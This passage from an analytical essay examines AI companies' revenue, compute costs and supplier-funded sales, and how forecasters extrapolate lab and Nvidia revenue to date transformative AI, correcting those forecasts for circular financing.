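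Anthropic's filing does not separate independent customers from the rest, but some of its figures are reassuring. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026 and together provided 74% of revenue. According to Fried, half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, spend that much, and Anthropic's bills came to less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. Companies like these can easily pay from their own income. But they make up only about 250 of the 11,900, and large users of coding models are often young software companies. A sharp fall in venture funding would show how much of this revenue is secure.

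A lab can also use venture money to charge less than its service costs to run. Anthropic could have been doing this in early 2025. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, calculates that the company then earned about 40 cents of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, including the cost of training new models. By the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 per dollar.

The cost of serving customers alone is lower still. Kahn puts it at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, on revenue of $16.3 billion, or 15 cents per dollar of sales. On average, Anthropic's customers pay several times what it costs to answer their requests. Anthropic may still lose money on some of them, such as a programmer with a flat monthly subscription who runs the model all day. But subscriptions were only 21% of revenue in the first nine months, and customers who pay by usage are charged for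 what they use.

In the third quarter, revenue per dollar of compute fell to $1.72, and Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to capacity that Anthropic rented at short notice and high prices. Anthropic would have made a profit without the roughly $2 billion it recorded in costs for matching donations, so the loss is not a sign that it was selling below cost. Competition may still push it toward doing so, since Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second quarter and the third.

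None of this is necessarily true of OpenAI, which had not published comparable accounts when Anthropic filed. OpenAI also has far more users than Anthropic who pay little or nothing. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026, and someone else has to pay for most of what they use.

### All generative AI, counted once

Customers also buy AI from companies other than the two labs. Exponential View, a research firm, estimates that customer spending on all generative AI had reached an annual rate of about $175 billion in June 2026. According to The AI Daily Brief, the firm also estimates that the industry earned $110 billion over the previous twelve months. The annual rate is higher because spending was growing fast.

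Like national statisticians, Exponential View avoids double counting by crediting each company only with the revenue it keeps. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives an example in which a Cursor customer's $100 splits into about $40 for Cursor, $30 for a lab and $30 for a cloud provider.

This method also handles a start-up that buys $130 of model use to sell for $100. The start-up loses $30 and the lab and the cloud share $130, so the total is again $100. The count correctly excludes the $30 that came from investors. However, it includes investors' money when the start-up is the final user. If a young biotechnology company spends venture funding on Claude to write its own software, the estimate counts the whole payment as end-customer revenue.

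A stricter count in Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* gives a much smaller number, $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026. It includes only revenue supported by company filings or executives' statements, and it removes overlaps. Dubach describes this as a conservative floor, since many companies sell AI without reporting it separately. According to the paper, three of the most widely cited estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of 40 because they measure different things. Some totals include the full price of any device with an AI feature.

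The floor of $63 billion to $73 billion and the estimate of $175 billion can both be right, because the floor leaves out revenue that companies have not documented, and the estimate is a current annual rate in a market that has grown several-fold in a year. Exponential View's $110 billion measures money already earned, so it is a fairer comparison with the floor. Even at the floor, AI is a large business with paying customers. Circular financing cannot have created that business, because both counts exclude payments between AI companies.

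### Revenue against spending on compute

According to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, while the industry spent about $100 billion building capacity. The gap looks proportionally wider in the annual figures. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle should together spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, compared with end-customer revenue of about $175 billion a year.

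Most of that gap comes from timing, so a fairer comparison spreads the cost over the life of the assets. The table uses Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that computing equipment makes up two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, with assumed lifetimes of five years for the equipment and 20 years for buildings and power systems.

| | Bought in 2025 | Bought in 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the five companies | $400 billion | $800 billion |
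| Equipment, cost per year of use | $53 billion | $107 billion |
| Buildings and power, cost per year of use | $7 billion | $13 billion |
| Total cost per year of use | $60 billion | $120 billion |

So $680 billion of the $800 billion pays for computing after the first year, and in that sense nearly all of the gap is investment ahead of demand. Today's customers do not appear to spend enough to support this capacity once it is running. They pay $175 billion, close to the $180 billion that two years of purchases cost per year of use, but data centre owners receive only part of that spending. The owners get about $30 of each $100 in the Cursor example, and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute.

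At those proportions, between $53 billion and $102 billion of customers' money reaches the companies that own the computers each year, which would cover 30% to 55% of the $180 billion. Roughly half to two-thirds of the capacity the five companies bought in 2025 and 2026 is therefore for future customers.

This estimate is rough and could be too low or too high. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta also use their new equipment for search, advertising, warehouses and ordinary cloud services, which earn substantial revenue not counted in the $175 billion. If a third of the spending had nothing to do with generative AI, customers would cover between 45% and 85% of the rest. But the calculation also overstates the share customers cover, because it omits electricity, staff and interest, and all spending by neoclouds and separate developers. Some of the 2026 equipment also won't be running until 2027 or later,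 when revenue will have changed.

The labs also buy computing ahead of demand. Anthropic spent roughly $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most $2.4 billion went to serving customers. About three-quarters of its computing therefore went to other uses, mainly developing models that it had yet to sell. Kahn puts research computing at $9.7 billion for the same period, but that is more than the whole compute bill, so it probably includes researchers' pay and other costs. Customers' payments covered Anthropic's research in 2026. If revenue stalled, Anthropic could cut back on research but would still owe the minimum payments on its computing capacity.

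## Forecasts that extrapolate AI revenue

Some forecasters use the growth of AI revenue to estimate when AI will transform the economy. They choose a revenue series, assume how fast it will keep growing, and calculate when it would reach a level that only a much more capable AI could earn. If R is current revenue, g is the factor by which it grows each year and T is the threshold, the calculation is:

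years to threshold = ln(T/R) / ln(g)

If AI labs' revenue started at $100 billion and tripled every year, it would reach $100 trillion, a little less than the size of the world economy, in about 6.3 years (ln(1,000)/ln(3), where ln is the natural logarithm).

| Yearly growth | Years to grow 1,000-fold | Extra years if the threshold is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 2.1 |
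| 10 times | 3.0 | 1.0 |

When growth is fast, even a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by only a year or two. An error in current revenue usually matters even less. For example, subtracting cloud companies' fees from Anthropic's revenue would lower it by about 8% and delay the date by a month at threefold annual growth. The growth factor matters most, and the formula assumes it never changes.

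### Nvidia's revenue and remote work

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, asked when AI would be able to do all remote work. He based his forecast on Nvidia's revenue because Nvidia publishes accounts every quarter and sells to the AI labs, the large technology companies and most other buyers of AI chips.

Erdil's threshold was roughly what the world pays people for work they can do from home. American workers receive about 60% of GDP, and jobs that can be done from home account for 46% of their wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion. Erdil lowered this to $20 trillion because such jobs are less common in other countries.

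Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter available to Erdil was $39.3 billion, or $157 billion at an annual rate. It had to grow about 127-fold, which he estimated would take seven or eight years if growth did not slow. That implies revenue would nearly double every year.

Erdil did not expect this. He gave full automation of remote work within ten years a probability of about 30%, and his median estimate was 20 years. Since early 2023, Nvidia had added about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter, and a straight line at that pace would take centuries to reach $20 trillion. He thought that was too pessimistic and preferred a path between linear and exponential growth, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. He also based his median on a separate argument that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced,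 and that chips would become cheap enough for this in about two decades.

Nvidia has since grown faster than Erdil expected. In the quarter to October 2026, its revenue was $463 billion at an annual rate, compared with about $300 billion on the straight line. Revenue grew about 1.85-fold a year over the 21 months to October 2026, which is within the range that his seven or eight years implied. Growth has also sped up, to 103% over the latest year. At that rate, revenue would reach $20 trillion in early 2032, slightly earlier than in the original extrapolation.

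This is good evidence against the straight line but only weak evidence against a gradual slowdown. If Nvidia had followed Erdil's middle path from the same starting growth, its annualised revenue would now be roughly $400 billion, not far below the actual figure. The paths separate much more over the next five doublings.

| Nvidia's growth after October 2026 | Approximate years to $20 trillion |
|---|---|
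| Revenue doubles every year | 5 |
| Each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before | 20 |
| Revenue rises by the latest quarter's amount every quarter | 60 |

The threshold may also be too high, because it assumes that customers would pay as much for AI as they now pay workers and that Nvidia would receive all of that money. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the wages, it could automate all remote work with $2 trillion in revenue. At its recent growth rate, Nvidia would reach that lower threshold more than three years sooner.

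### The labs' revenue

Chip sales include capacity that nobody has yet paid to use, so other forecasters start from the labs' revenue. The *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) includes a simple extrapolation of this kind. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years. The extrapolation starts with frontier labs' revenue at about $20 billion, growing about 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031.

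You and Bye did a similar calculation in August 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined run rate had just passed $100 billion. If that run rate tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. They called this extrapolation very naive and not a reasonable forecast, but used it to argue that either the labs' growth slows within six years or AI reshapes the whole economy, so each further year of tripling would be important evidence.

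Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded to Erdil in 2025 with a version that used a lower threshold. He asked when AI would account for 20% of American GDP, about $6 trillion. Customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it, so he guessed that each dollar of AI revenue might add ten dollars to GDP. AI companies would then need only $600 billion of American revenue. He estimated that their American revenue would be about $10 billion in 2025, half of their worldwide total, and that it was tripling each year. The formula gives ln(60)/ln(3), or 3.7 years, so they would reach the threshold in 2029.

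Greenblatt said he did not particularly like the method. Progress might stall, investors might not provide enough money, or chip factories might run out of capacity around 2029. Growth could also speed up if better models opened more kinds of work. He gave AI companies about a 35% chance of keeping up at least this pace and reaching the threshold before 2030. So far they are ahead of that pace. Tripling the worldwide figure of $20 billion would give $60 billion in 2026, and Anthropic alone had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year.

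Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, reached the earliest dates by using Anthropic's revenue alone. Early in 2026 he noted that it had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion. He guessed that the leading lab would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when it built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined loosely as the point at which removing the AIs would slow AI research more than removing the humans. At tenfold growth, Anthropic would reach the bottom of that range at the end of 2026 and the top at the end of 2028. The dates are only two years apart, despite the hundredfold range in revenue, because the assumed growth is so fast.

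Larsen was more confident in the threshold than in the growth, which he suspected would slow. Anthropic has stayed close to his projection in 2026, with its run rate rising about ninefold by the end of October. But most of that growth came early in the year, and Sacra's estimates imply that revenue has grown at a rate of only about 2.3-fold a year since July. If Anthropic reaches $90 billion in December and keeps that pace, it will reach $10 trillion in 2032 rather than 2028.

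| Forecast | Revenue series | Yearly growth | Threshold | Date if growth never slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | Nvidia | About 1.9 times | $20 trillion, the pay for all remote work | 2032 or 2033 |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | AI companies, American sales | 3 times | $600 billion, for a fifth of American GDP | 2029 |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Frontier labs | 4.1 times | $100 trillion | End of 2031 |
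| Larsen, early 2026 | Anthropic | 10 times | $100 billion to $10 trillion | End of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| You and Bye, August 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 3 times | The size of the world economy | About 2032 |

Three of these forecasts fall in the early 2030s, partly by coincidence. Erdil combined slow growth with a large starting revenue, while the AI Futures Project combined fast growth with a small starting revenue and a threshold five times as high.

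The choice of revenue series matters more when the threshold is the same. From their autumn levels, Nvidia would reach $20 trillion in about 5 years at its latest growth rate, while Anthropic would take 2.4 years at tenfold growth but 6.6 years at its pace since July. Anthropic's past growth also includes business won from OpenAI, and a lab cannot gain market share forever. Nvidia's revenue avoids that problem, but it depends on how much capacity its customers expect to need.

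### From revenue to automated coding

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added revenue to the AI Futures Project's more detailed model, which estimates when AI will automate AI research. The first milestone is an "Automated Coder", an AI so good at programming that the leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Revenue is one of three ways to estimate how capable such an AI would have to be. It works as follows:

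1. The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. The leading models scored 161 in August 2026, and the score was rising by about 15 points a year.
2. The authors fit a curve from this score to the leading lab's annualised revenue. So far revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points.
3. They guess what the leading lab's revenue will be when it first has an Automated Coder.
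4. The curve turns that revenue into a capability score.
5. The model simulates when a lab will reach that score, given the growth of its computing power, improvements in its software, and any speed-up from AI that helps with research.

Suppose the leading lab earns $65 billion a year now and would earn $650 billion a year when it had an Automated Coder, a threshold invented for this example. On the historical curve, the lab needs 15 more points, or about a year of progress. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow and assumes a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, reaching the threshold would take 14 to 17 months. If the threshold were $6.5 trillion, it would take twice as long.

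The model does not use revenue after the Automated Coder. From there, it estimates how quickly AI acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, and how much faster AI research goes once AI does all of it.

Linking revenue to capability instead of time improves on the simple formula. If labs could not build data centres quickly enough, the model would predict slower gains in capability and therefore slower revenue growth, while the simple formula would still predict the same tripling of revenue. But the curve attributes all past revenue growth to capability, although the labs have also devoted more of their computing to customers and raised their profit margins.

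The authors gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much faster programmers work with AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August 2026 and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. If their speed without AI is 1, the gain from AI would have to grow from 1 to 19. He estimated that this gain doubled every five months, so the formula used in the revenue forecasts gives about 21 months, or May 2028.

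The third method uses coding time horizons, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the AI evaluation organisation METR. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging, but the methods use the same forecasts of computing power and software progress, and the same people guessed the remaining numbers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards numbers that confirmed their views. Their final forecasts also differed more than the methods did, with medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland.

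### Fast growth usually slows

Most companies that grow very fast slow down as they get larger. Josh You, replying to Schubert (2026) in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, cited data showing that the growth rate of fast-growing software companies with more than $50 million of revenue typically falls by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Erdil assumes a slightly smaller slowdown of 30% per doubling.

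The two labs' revenue would have to double about ten more times to match the size of the world economy. At threefold annual growth, each doubling takes about seven and a half months, so ten would take a little over six years. If the labs instead followed the historical pattern, with each doubling taking 1.5 times as long as the one before, the same ten would take more than a century.

Whole industries have slowed in this way too. By Erdil's figures, the revenue of the world's internet companies doubled about ten times in a decade, from under $1 billion in 1990 to $800 billion in 2000. It is still below $10 trillion, so it has doubled fewer than four times since. Extrapolating the growth of the 1990s would have put their revenue above today's world output by 2008.

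The labs have broken the usual pattern so far. Their combined revenue grew about threefold in 2024, more than fourfold in 2025 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year up to August 2026. You and Bye suggest two explanations. The first is that coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, may have become good enough in late 2025 to set off a single burst of growth. ChatGPT did the same for OpenAI when it raised annual revenue from tens of millions of dollars to $1 billion in about a year. In that case growth would slow again, as OpenAI's did in 2024. The second is that better models may keep opening up new kinds of work, each with its own burst of growth.

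A burst of revenue growth can end suddenly even at a large company. Zoom and Moderna more than doubled their quarterly revenue during the Covid-19 pandemic, starting from annualized rates above $1 billion, and then stopped growing when the emergency passed. The AI labs have had no comparable emergency, so a sudden collapse is less likely, but Anthropic's growth since July already looks more like an ordinary slowdown.

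The supply of computing power also limits revenue growth. A lab's revenue is the computing it uses to serve customers multiplied by what it earns per unit. If its computing triples in a year, the lab can grow revenue tenfold only by earning more than three times as much per unit or by shifting computing from research to customers. Erdil estimated in April 2025 that revenue per AI chip had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, at about $10,000 a year for each top-end chip of the time. He concluded that nearly all the industry's growth had come from adding chips.

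Anthropic's revenue per dollar of spending on compute and infrastructure rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which explains how its revenue grew so much faster than its computing. But the ratio fell in the third quarter, and customers will not keep paying higher prices when they can switch to a rival. Growth in Anthropic's computing is therefore probably a better guide to its future revenue than its past revenue growth.

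### Few years of data

The labs have had substantial revenue only since 2023, so a forecast to 2032 covers a longer period than the data. The early data are also sparse. Epoch AI's series for 2023 and 2024 relied on press reports, which gave seven monthly figures for OpenAI and four for Anthropic.

With so few years of data, a forecast can depend heavily on which period's growth it extrapolates. If the two labs' revenue kept growing from August 2026 at its 2024 rate, it would increase 1,000-fold in about six years. At its 2026 rate, that would take less than three and a half years. You and Bye note that growth within 2026 may already be slowing, since the labs' revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again, but they warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take such calculations literally.

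### Revenue can lag or lead capability

Because businesses take time to adopt a new model, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. Labs also use new models internally before they sell them, so an AI that transformed AI research might earn almost nothing at first.

Price competition also holds revenue down. One reader of the AI Futures Project's update pointed out that capability could rise indefinitely while revenue stayed flat.

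Revenue can also grow faster than AI capabilities. A small improvement that makes a model just reliable enough for programming may multiply sales. Another reader objected that a lab can sell more computing without getting much closer to an AI that works without human programmers. When the AI Futures Project scored *AI 2027* against events, the labs' revenue was at about 80% of the predicted level, but AI's speed-up of research was at only 17%. Revenue later overtook the prediction. The project had by then lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start, which accounts for part of the gap, but judging the scenario by revenue alone would still have made it look far more accurate.

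This weakens any claim that a given revenue proves a given capability. Critics of Larsen's argument noted that Walmart's revenue is about $700 billion a year and nobody takes that as a sign of AGI, but the comparison is not quite fair because Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened in another shop. A better objection is that models only slightly better than today's might earn $10 trillion a year after another decade of adoption. Larsen's inference is therefore much stronger if AI reaches that revenue by 2029 than if it does so by 2036, because companies could not rebuild whole industries around slightly better models in three years.

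### Whether a trend is evidence

Critics also called Larsen's argument circular. If Anthropic can earn $10 trillion only by building AGI, then anyone who expects it to earn that much has already assumed AGI. One critic compared the argument to extrapolating the growth of a puppy that has doubled in size in a few weeks. If the trend continued, the puppy would soon be larger than any dog that has ever lived, which would require it to be a mutant, but nobody concludes from its early growth that it is one.

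The comparison is useful but incomplete. Everyone knows roughly how large dogs get, but nobody knows of a limit on how much of today's human work AI could do. Past revenue growth is also evidence of how fast AI is becoming useful, though it cannot establish how long the growth will last. The argument becomes circular in its second half, where it uses forecast revenue as evidence for the technology that would have to produce that revenue.

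Yarrow Bouchard made a broader version of this objection in reply to Schubert, arguing that an extrapolation needs an explanation of what drives the growth and what will stop it. A driver who presses the accelerator does not expect the car to reach the speed of light, because the driver knows both of these things about the car. Bouchard also argued that the growth so far fits an investment bubble or a set of useful but narrow products.

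You and Bye offer a mechanism in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing, and the computing produces better AI. This answers part of the objection but leaves open how much each extra dollar of computing will improve AI. The mechanism would also work with investors' money in place of revenue, for as long as investors kept providing it.

### How much weight revenue deserves

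Schubert considers revenue the least theoretical evidence available for a forecast of this kind, because it requires no theory of intelligence. Earlier forecasters compared the computing used to train AI with estimates of the computing done by human brains, and their results varied by decades depending on which biological process they chose. METR's time horizons come closer to real work, but they rely on unusually well-defined tasks. Schubert argues that "hype" describes valuations and investment better than it describes what people spend on using AI, and that anyone who expects growth to slow dramatically should explain why.

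This is a strong argument about what AI is worth now, but a weaker one about the future. Fast-growing companies normally slow down dramatically, so people who expect growth to continue also need to explain why. The argument also applies better to the labs' revenue than to Nvidia's, most of which is other companies' investment spending.

The AI Futures Project gives revenue some weight for a similar reason. AI could in principle do every kind of work, so it might escape the limits that stopped earlier technologies. But the project trusts its capability model more. Revenue trends change often, and it would rather predict the computing, research and automation that cause the changes. It is also unclear how much revenue would correspond to AGI. Coding uplift has a clearer endpoint than revenue, and time horizons are easier to measure. Still, revenue is harder to game than a test, and it does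 not depend on programmers' estimates of how much AI helps them.

Evidence from inside a lab prompted the forecasters' latest revision. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' August model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance by then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) concluded that AI would probably replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. It supported the new forecast with five simple extrapolations, none of which used revenue.

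## How supplier money changes those forecasts

Erdil, Greenblatt and the other forecasters used companies' reported revenue. If suppliers funded part of that revenue, customers' own spending starts lower than the forecasters assumed and may also be growing more slowly. An estimate of the supplier-funded share can correct the time-to-threshold formula, ln(T/R)/ln(g), for both errors.

### Correcting the starting revenue and the growth rate

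Call the supplier-funded share s. A company with revenue R then has independent revenue of R(1 − s), which customers paid with money that the company neither provided nor made possible. Erdil's $20 trillion threshold is roughly what employers pay people for remote work. They pay it out of their own income, so independent revenue is the right figure to compare with it. Replacing R with R(1 − s) gives:

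years to threshold = ln(T/R) / ln(g) + ln(1/(1 − s)) / ln(g)

The first part is the original forecast and the second is the delay. As long as s stays constant, g does not change, because reported and independent revenue grow at the same rate. If suppliers fund 30% of revenue and revenue triples every year, the delay is 0.32 years, or about four months.

| Constant supplier-funded share | Delay if revenue doubles each year | Delay if it triples | Delay if it grows tenfold |
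|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 months | 1 month | Half a month |
| 30% | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 8 months | 4 months |

A rising share does more damage, because it makes growth look faster than it is. If the share goes from s0 to s1 in a year, then:

reported growth = independent growth × (1 − s0) / (1 − s1)

Suppose, with inputs chosen only for illustration, that the share rises from 5% to 20% in a year while customers' own spending doubles.

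| Illustrative case | A year ago | Now | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $84 billion | $200 billion | 2.4 times |
| Supplier-funded part | $4 billion | $40 billion | 9.5 times |
| Independent revenue | $80 billion | $160 billion | 2 times |

A forecaster who extrapolated the reported figures would expect revenue to grow from $200 billion to $20 trillion in 5.3 years. Independent revenue, starting at $160 billion and doubling every year, would take about 7 years to reach $20 trillion. Slower growth accounts for about 16 months of the 20-month difference, and the lower starting point for the other four.

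The 5.3-year forecast also assumes that reported revenue keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. If customers' own spending only doubles each year, that growth requires the supplier-funded share of revenue to keep rising. The share would have to reach 68% by the end of the forecast, when the supplier would be funding $13.6 trillion of purchases a year, which few people would openly assume.

The share cannot rise forever, so the extra growth is temporary. Once the share levels off, reported revenue grows only as fast as customers' own spending, even if customers have not changed their behaviour. If the share fell from 20% back to 5% in a year when customers' own spending doubled, reported revenue would grow only 1.7-fold, and a forecaster might conclude that demand was slowing.

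The share of revenue funded by suppliers is likely to rise just when an accurate forecast is most valuable. Customers who can't raise money elsewhere turn to their suppliers, as Lucent's did in 2001, so reported growth can hold up for a while after independent demand has weakened.

### Chip revenue and lab revenue

Erdil's forecast uses Nvidia's revenue, which is the most exposed to this problem. The supplier-funded share of that revenue was between zero and 39% in the first half of Nvidia's 2027 financial year. If it stayed at 39% and revenue doubled annually, the forecast would be about nine months too early. But the share was probably much lower a year before, since Nvidia's purchases of stock in other companies rose from about 3% of its revenue in the nine months ending in October 2025 to about 20% in the same months of 2026.

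The table applies the correction to those nine-month periods, in which Nvidia's revenue doubled. It starts from the October 2026 quarter's annualised revenue of $463 billion. The fractions in the first column are illustrative because the share of the money that came back as chip sales is unknown.

| Part of Nvidia's share purchases that returned as chip sales | Supplier-funded share, 2025 | Supplier-funded share, 2026 | Independent growth | Years to $20 trillion |
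|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 2.0 times | 5.5 |
| Half | 2% | 10% | 1.8 times | 6.5 |
| All | 3% | 20% | 1.65 times | 8.0 |

The last row is unlikely for the same reasons that the 39% upper limit is too high. But the table leaves out trade credit and neoclouds' borrowing, so the middle row is not necessarily too pessimistic. Supplier money could plausibly move a forecast based on Nvidia's revenue by a year or more. That is much less than the 15-year difference between a forecast that extrapolates Nvidia's doubling and one that assumes its growth slows gradually.

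Nvidia's investments are also uneven. It spent $42.4 billion on shares in the six months to July, or 24% of revenue, but about $15.7 billion in the October quarter, or 14%. If all that money came back as sales, Nvidia's independent revenue would have grown faster than its reported revenue in the latest quarter. This correction is therefore more reliable with a full year of data, and preferably several.

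Labs' revenue is much less exposed, because a supplier's investment in a lab does not count as revenue. Under the harsh assumptions about Anthropic's five largest customers and its rule-breakers, at most 32% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was in doubt. If that share were constant, a forecast assuming threefold annual growth would be about four months too early. At Anthropic's slower growth rate since July, it would be less than six months too early.

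There is also little sign that the doubtful share of Anthropic's revenue has been rising. Its two largest customers provided 24% of revenue in 2025, and no customer provided more than 10% in 2026. If the doubtful revenue came from those large customers, spending by everyone else grew slightly faster than the total.

Selling below cost is harder to correct for, because customers do pay the reported revenue. If a lab charges $1.00 for a service that costs $1.50 to provide, and customers would halve their use at $1.50, then charging the full cost would cut the lab's revenue by 25%. The subsidy therefore has the same effect as a supplier-funded share of 25%. Any such subsidy at Anthropic has probably shrunk since early 2025, because the company's revenue now exceeds its spending on compute.

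The AI Futures Project's curve from revenue to capability is even less sensitive. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so removing 32% of revenue shifts the curve by about 2.5 points, or two months of progress.

A change in growth matters much more for a forecast than any of these corrections. In the extrapolation by You and Bye, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples every year. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan. OpenAI would not explain how it calculates the figure.

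OpenAI's stalled sales could also make it more dependent on suppliers. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, 80% more than it first planned, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it holds $130 billion, so it is not about to run out of money. But if outside investors stay reluctant, suppliers are the obvious place to turn, and any money they provide would support chip and cloud revenue while OpenAI's own sales did not grow.

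### Financed chips still train models

These corrections estimate when customers would spend enough of their own money to reach a threshold. They may mislead someone who wants to know when AI will be *able* to do the work, because chips bought with supplier money perform the same calculations as any others. Supplier money can therefore speed up AI progress even while it exaggerates demand.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, which he takes from Greenblatt, of how money for chips turns into better AI:

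software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Software progress here means improvement in the methods and code that labs use to build models. Researchers need compute to run the experiments that test their ideas, so researchers and compute are each of little use without the other. Doubling research compute alone would make software progress about 37% faster.

The same formula gives a rough idea of what would happen to a lab if the supplier-funded part of its research compute disappeared.

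| Supplier-funded part of research compute | Speed of software progress without it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 88% of the current speed |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 48% |

The exponents are estimates, and the calculation holds labour constant. AI now does much of the research labour and also needs compute, so the real loss would probably be larger. Customers' payments covered Anthropic's computing bill in the first nine months of 2026 but not in 2025, so investors' money, some of it from suppliers, probably helped Anthropic reach its current capabilities sooner.

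Tadepalli disputes METR's estimate that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. He argues that Anthropic would have expanded its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. If he is right, the acceleration depends more on Anthropic's ability to pay for chips than METR's estimate implies.

Extra chips can also reveal methods that work well only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A lab without the money for large runs might discard the technique. Davidson guesses that such techniques are only a small obstacle to AI speeding up its own development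 without more chips, so they are a modest argument for the value of financed chips.

But much recent progress has needed little extra training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He says that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these were the most capable models available when they came out.

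A training run of that size costs little compared with a lab's total spending. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a rent of $2.95 an hour for Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022 that can do about 10^15 calculations a second. If a lab gets 40% of that speed in practice, 10^26 calculations cost roughly $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. Even so, Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs also need it for experiments, generating training data and later stages of training.

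Algorithmic progress comes from better data as well as better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 calculations, ten million times fewer than a 10^26-calculation run, so the proportions may differ for frontier models.

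A lab that lost supplier money would therefore mainly have to cut experiments, and could still afford to train a frontier model. The effect would also be gradual. For example, an industry might own 100 units of computing and have been buying 60 more each year. If it buys only 30 the next year while 20 wear out, chip sales halve but its total computing still grows by 10%. Use and capability could then keep rising while Nvidia's revenue collapsed, much as internet traffic kept growing after 2001 while Lucent's revenue fell. Someone extrapolating Nvidia's revenue would wrongly conclude that AI progress had reversed.

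A slump might help labs that still have money. If rents fell by 30% to 40%, the same budget would rent 43% to 67% more compute. In Tadepalli's model, that would speed up software progress by 17% to 26%. The actual gain would be smaller, since labs have already agreed prices for much of their compute, and a slump that cut rents would probably cut their funding too. A lab that lost half its research budget while rents fell by 40% would have a sixth less compute and about 8% slower progress.

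### Other reasons revenue and capability diverge

Prices can fall while models improve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the "hardest to game", but notes that competition from open models tends to hold prices below what AI is worth to customers. This competition is growing, and Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December. Falling prices make revenue understate AI's usefulness, which is the opposite of the error that supplier money can cause.

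Customers also keep adopting models after the models stop improving. If capabilities froze in August 2027, after another strong year in which the two labs' revenue passed $300 billion, You and Bye think AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Revenue would then more than triple with no further progress.

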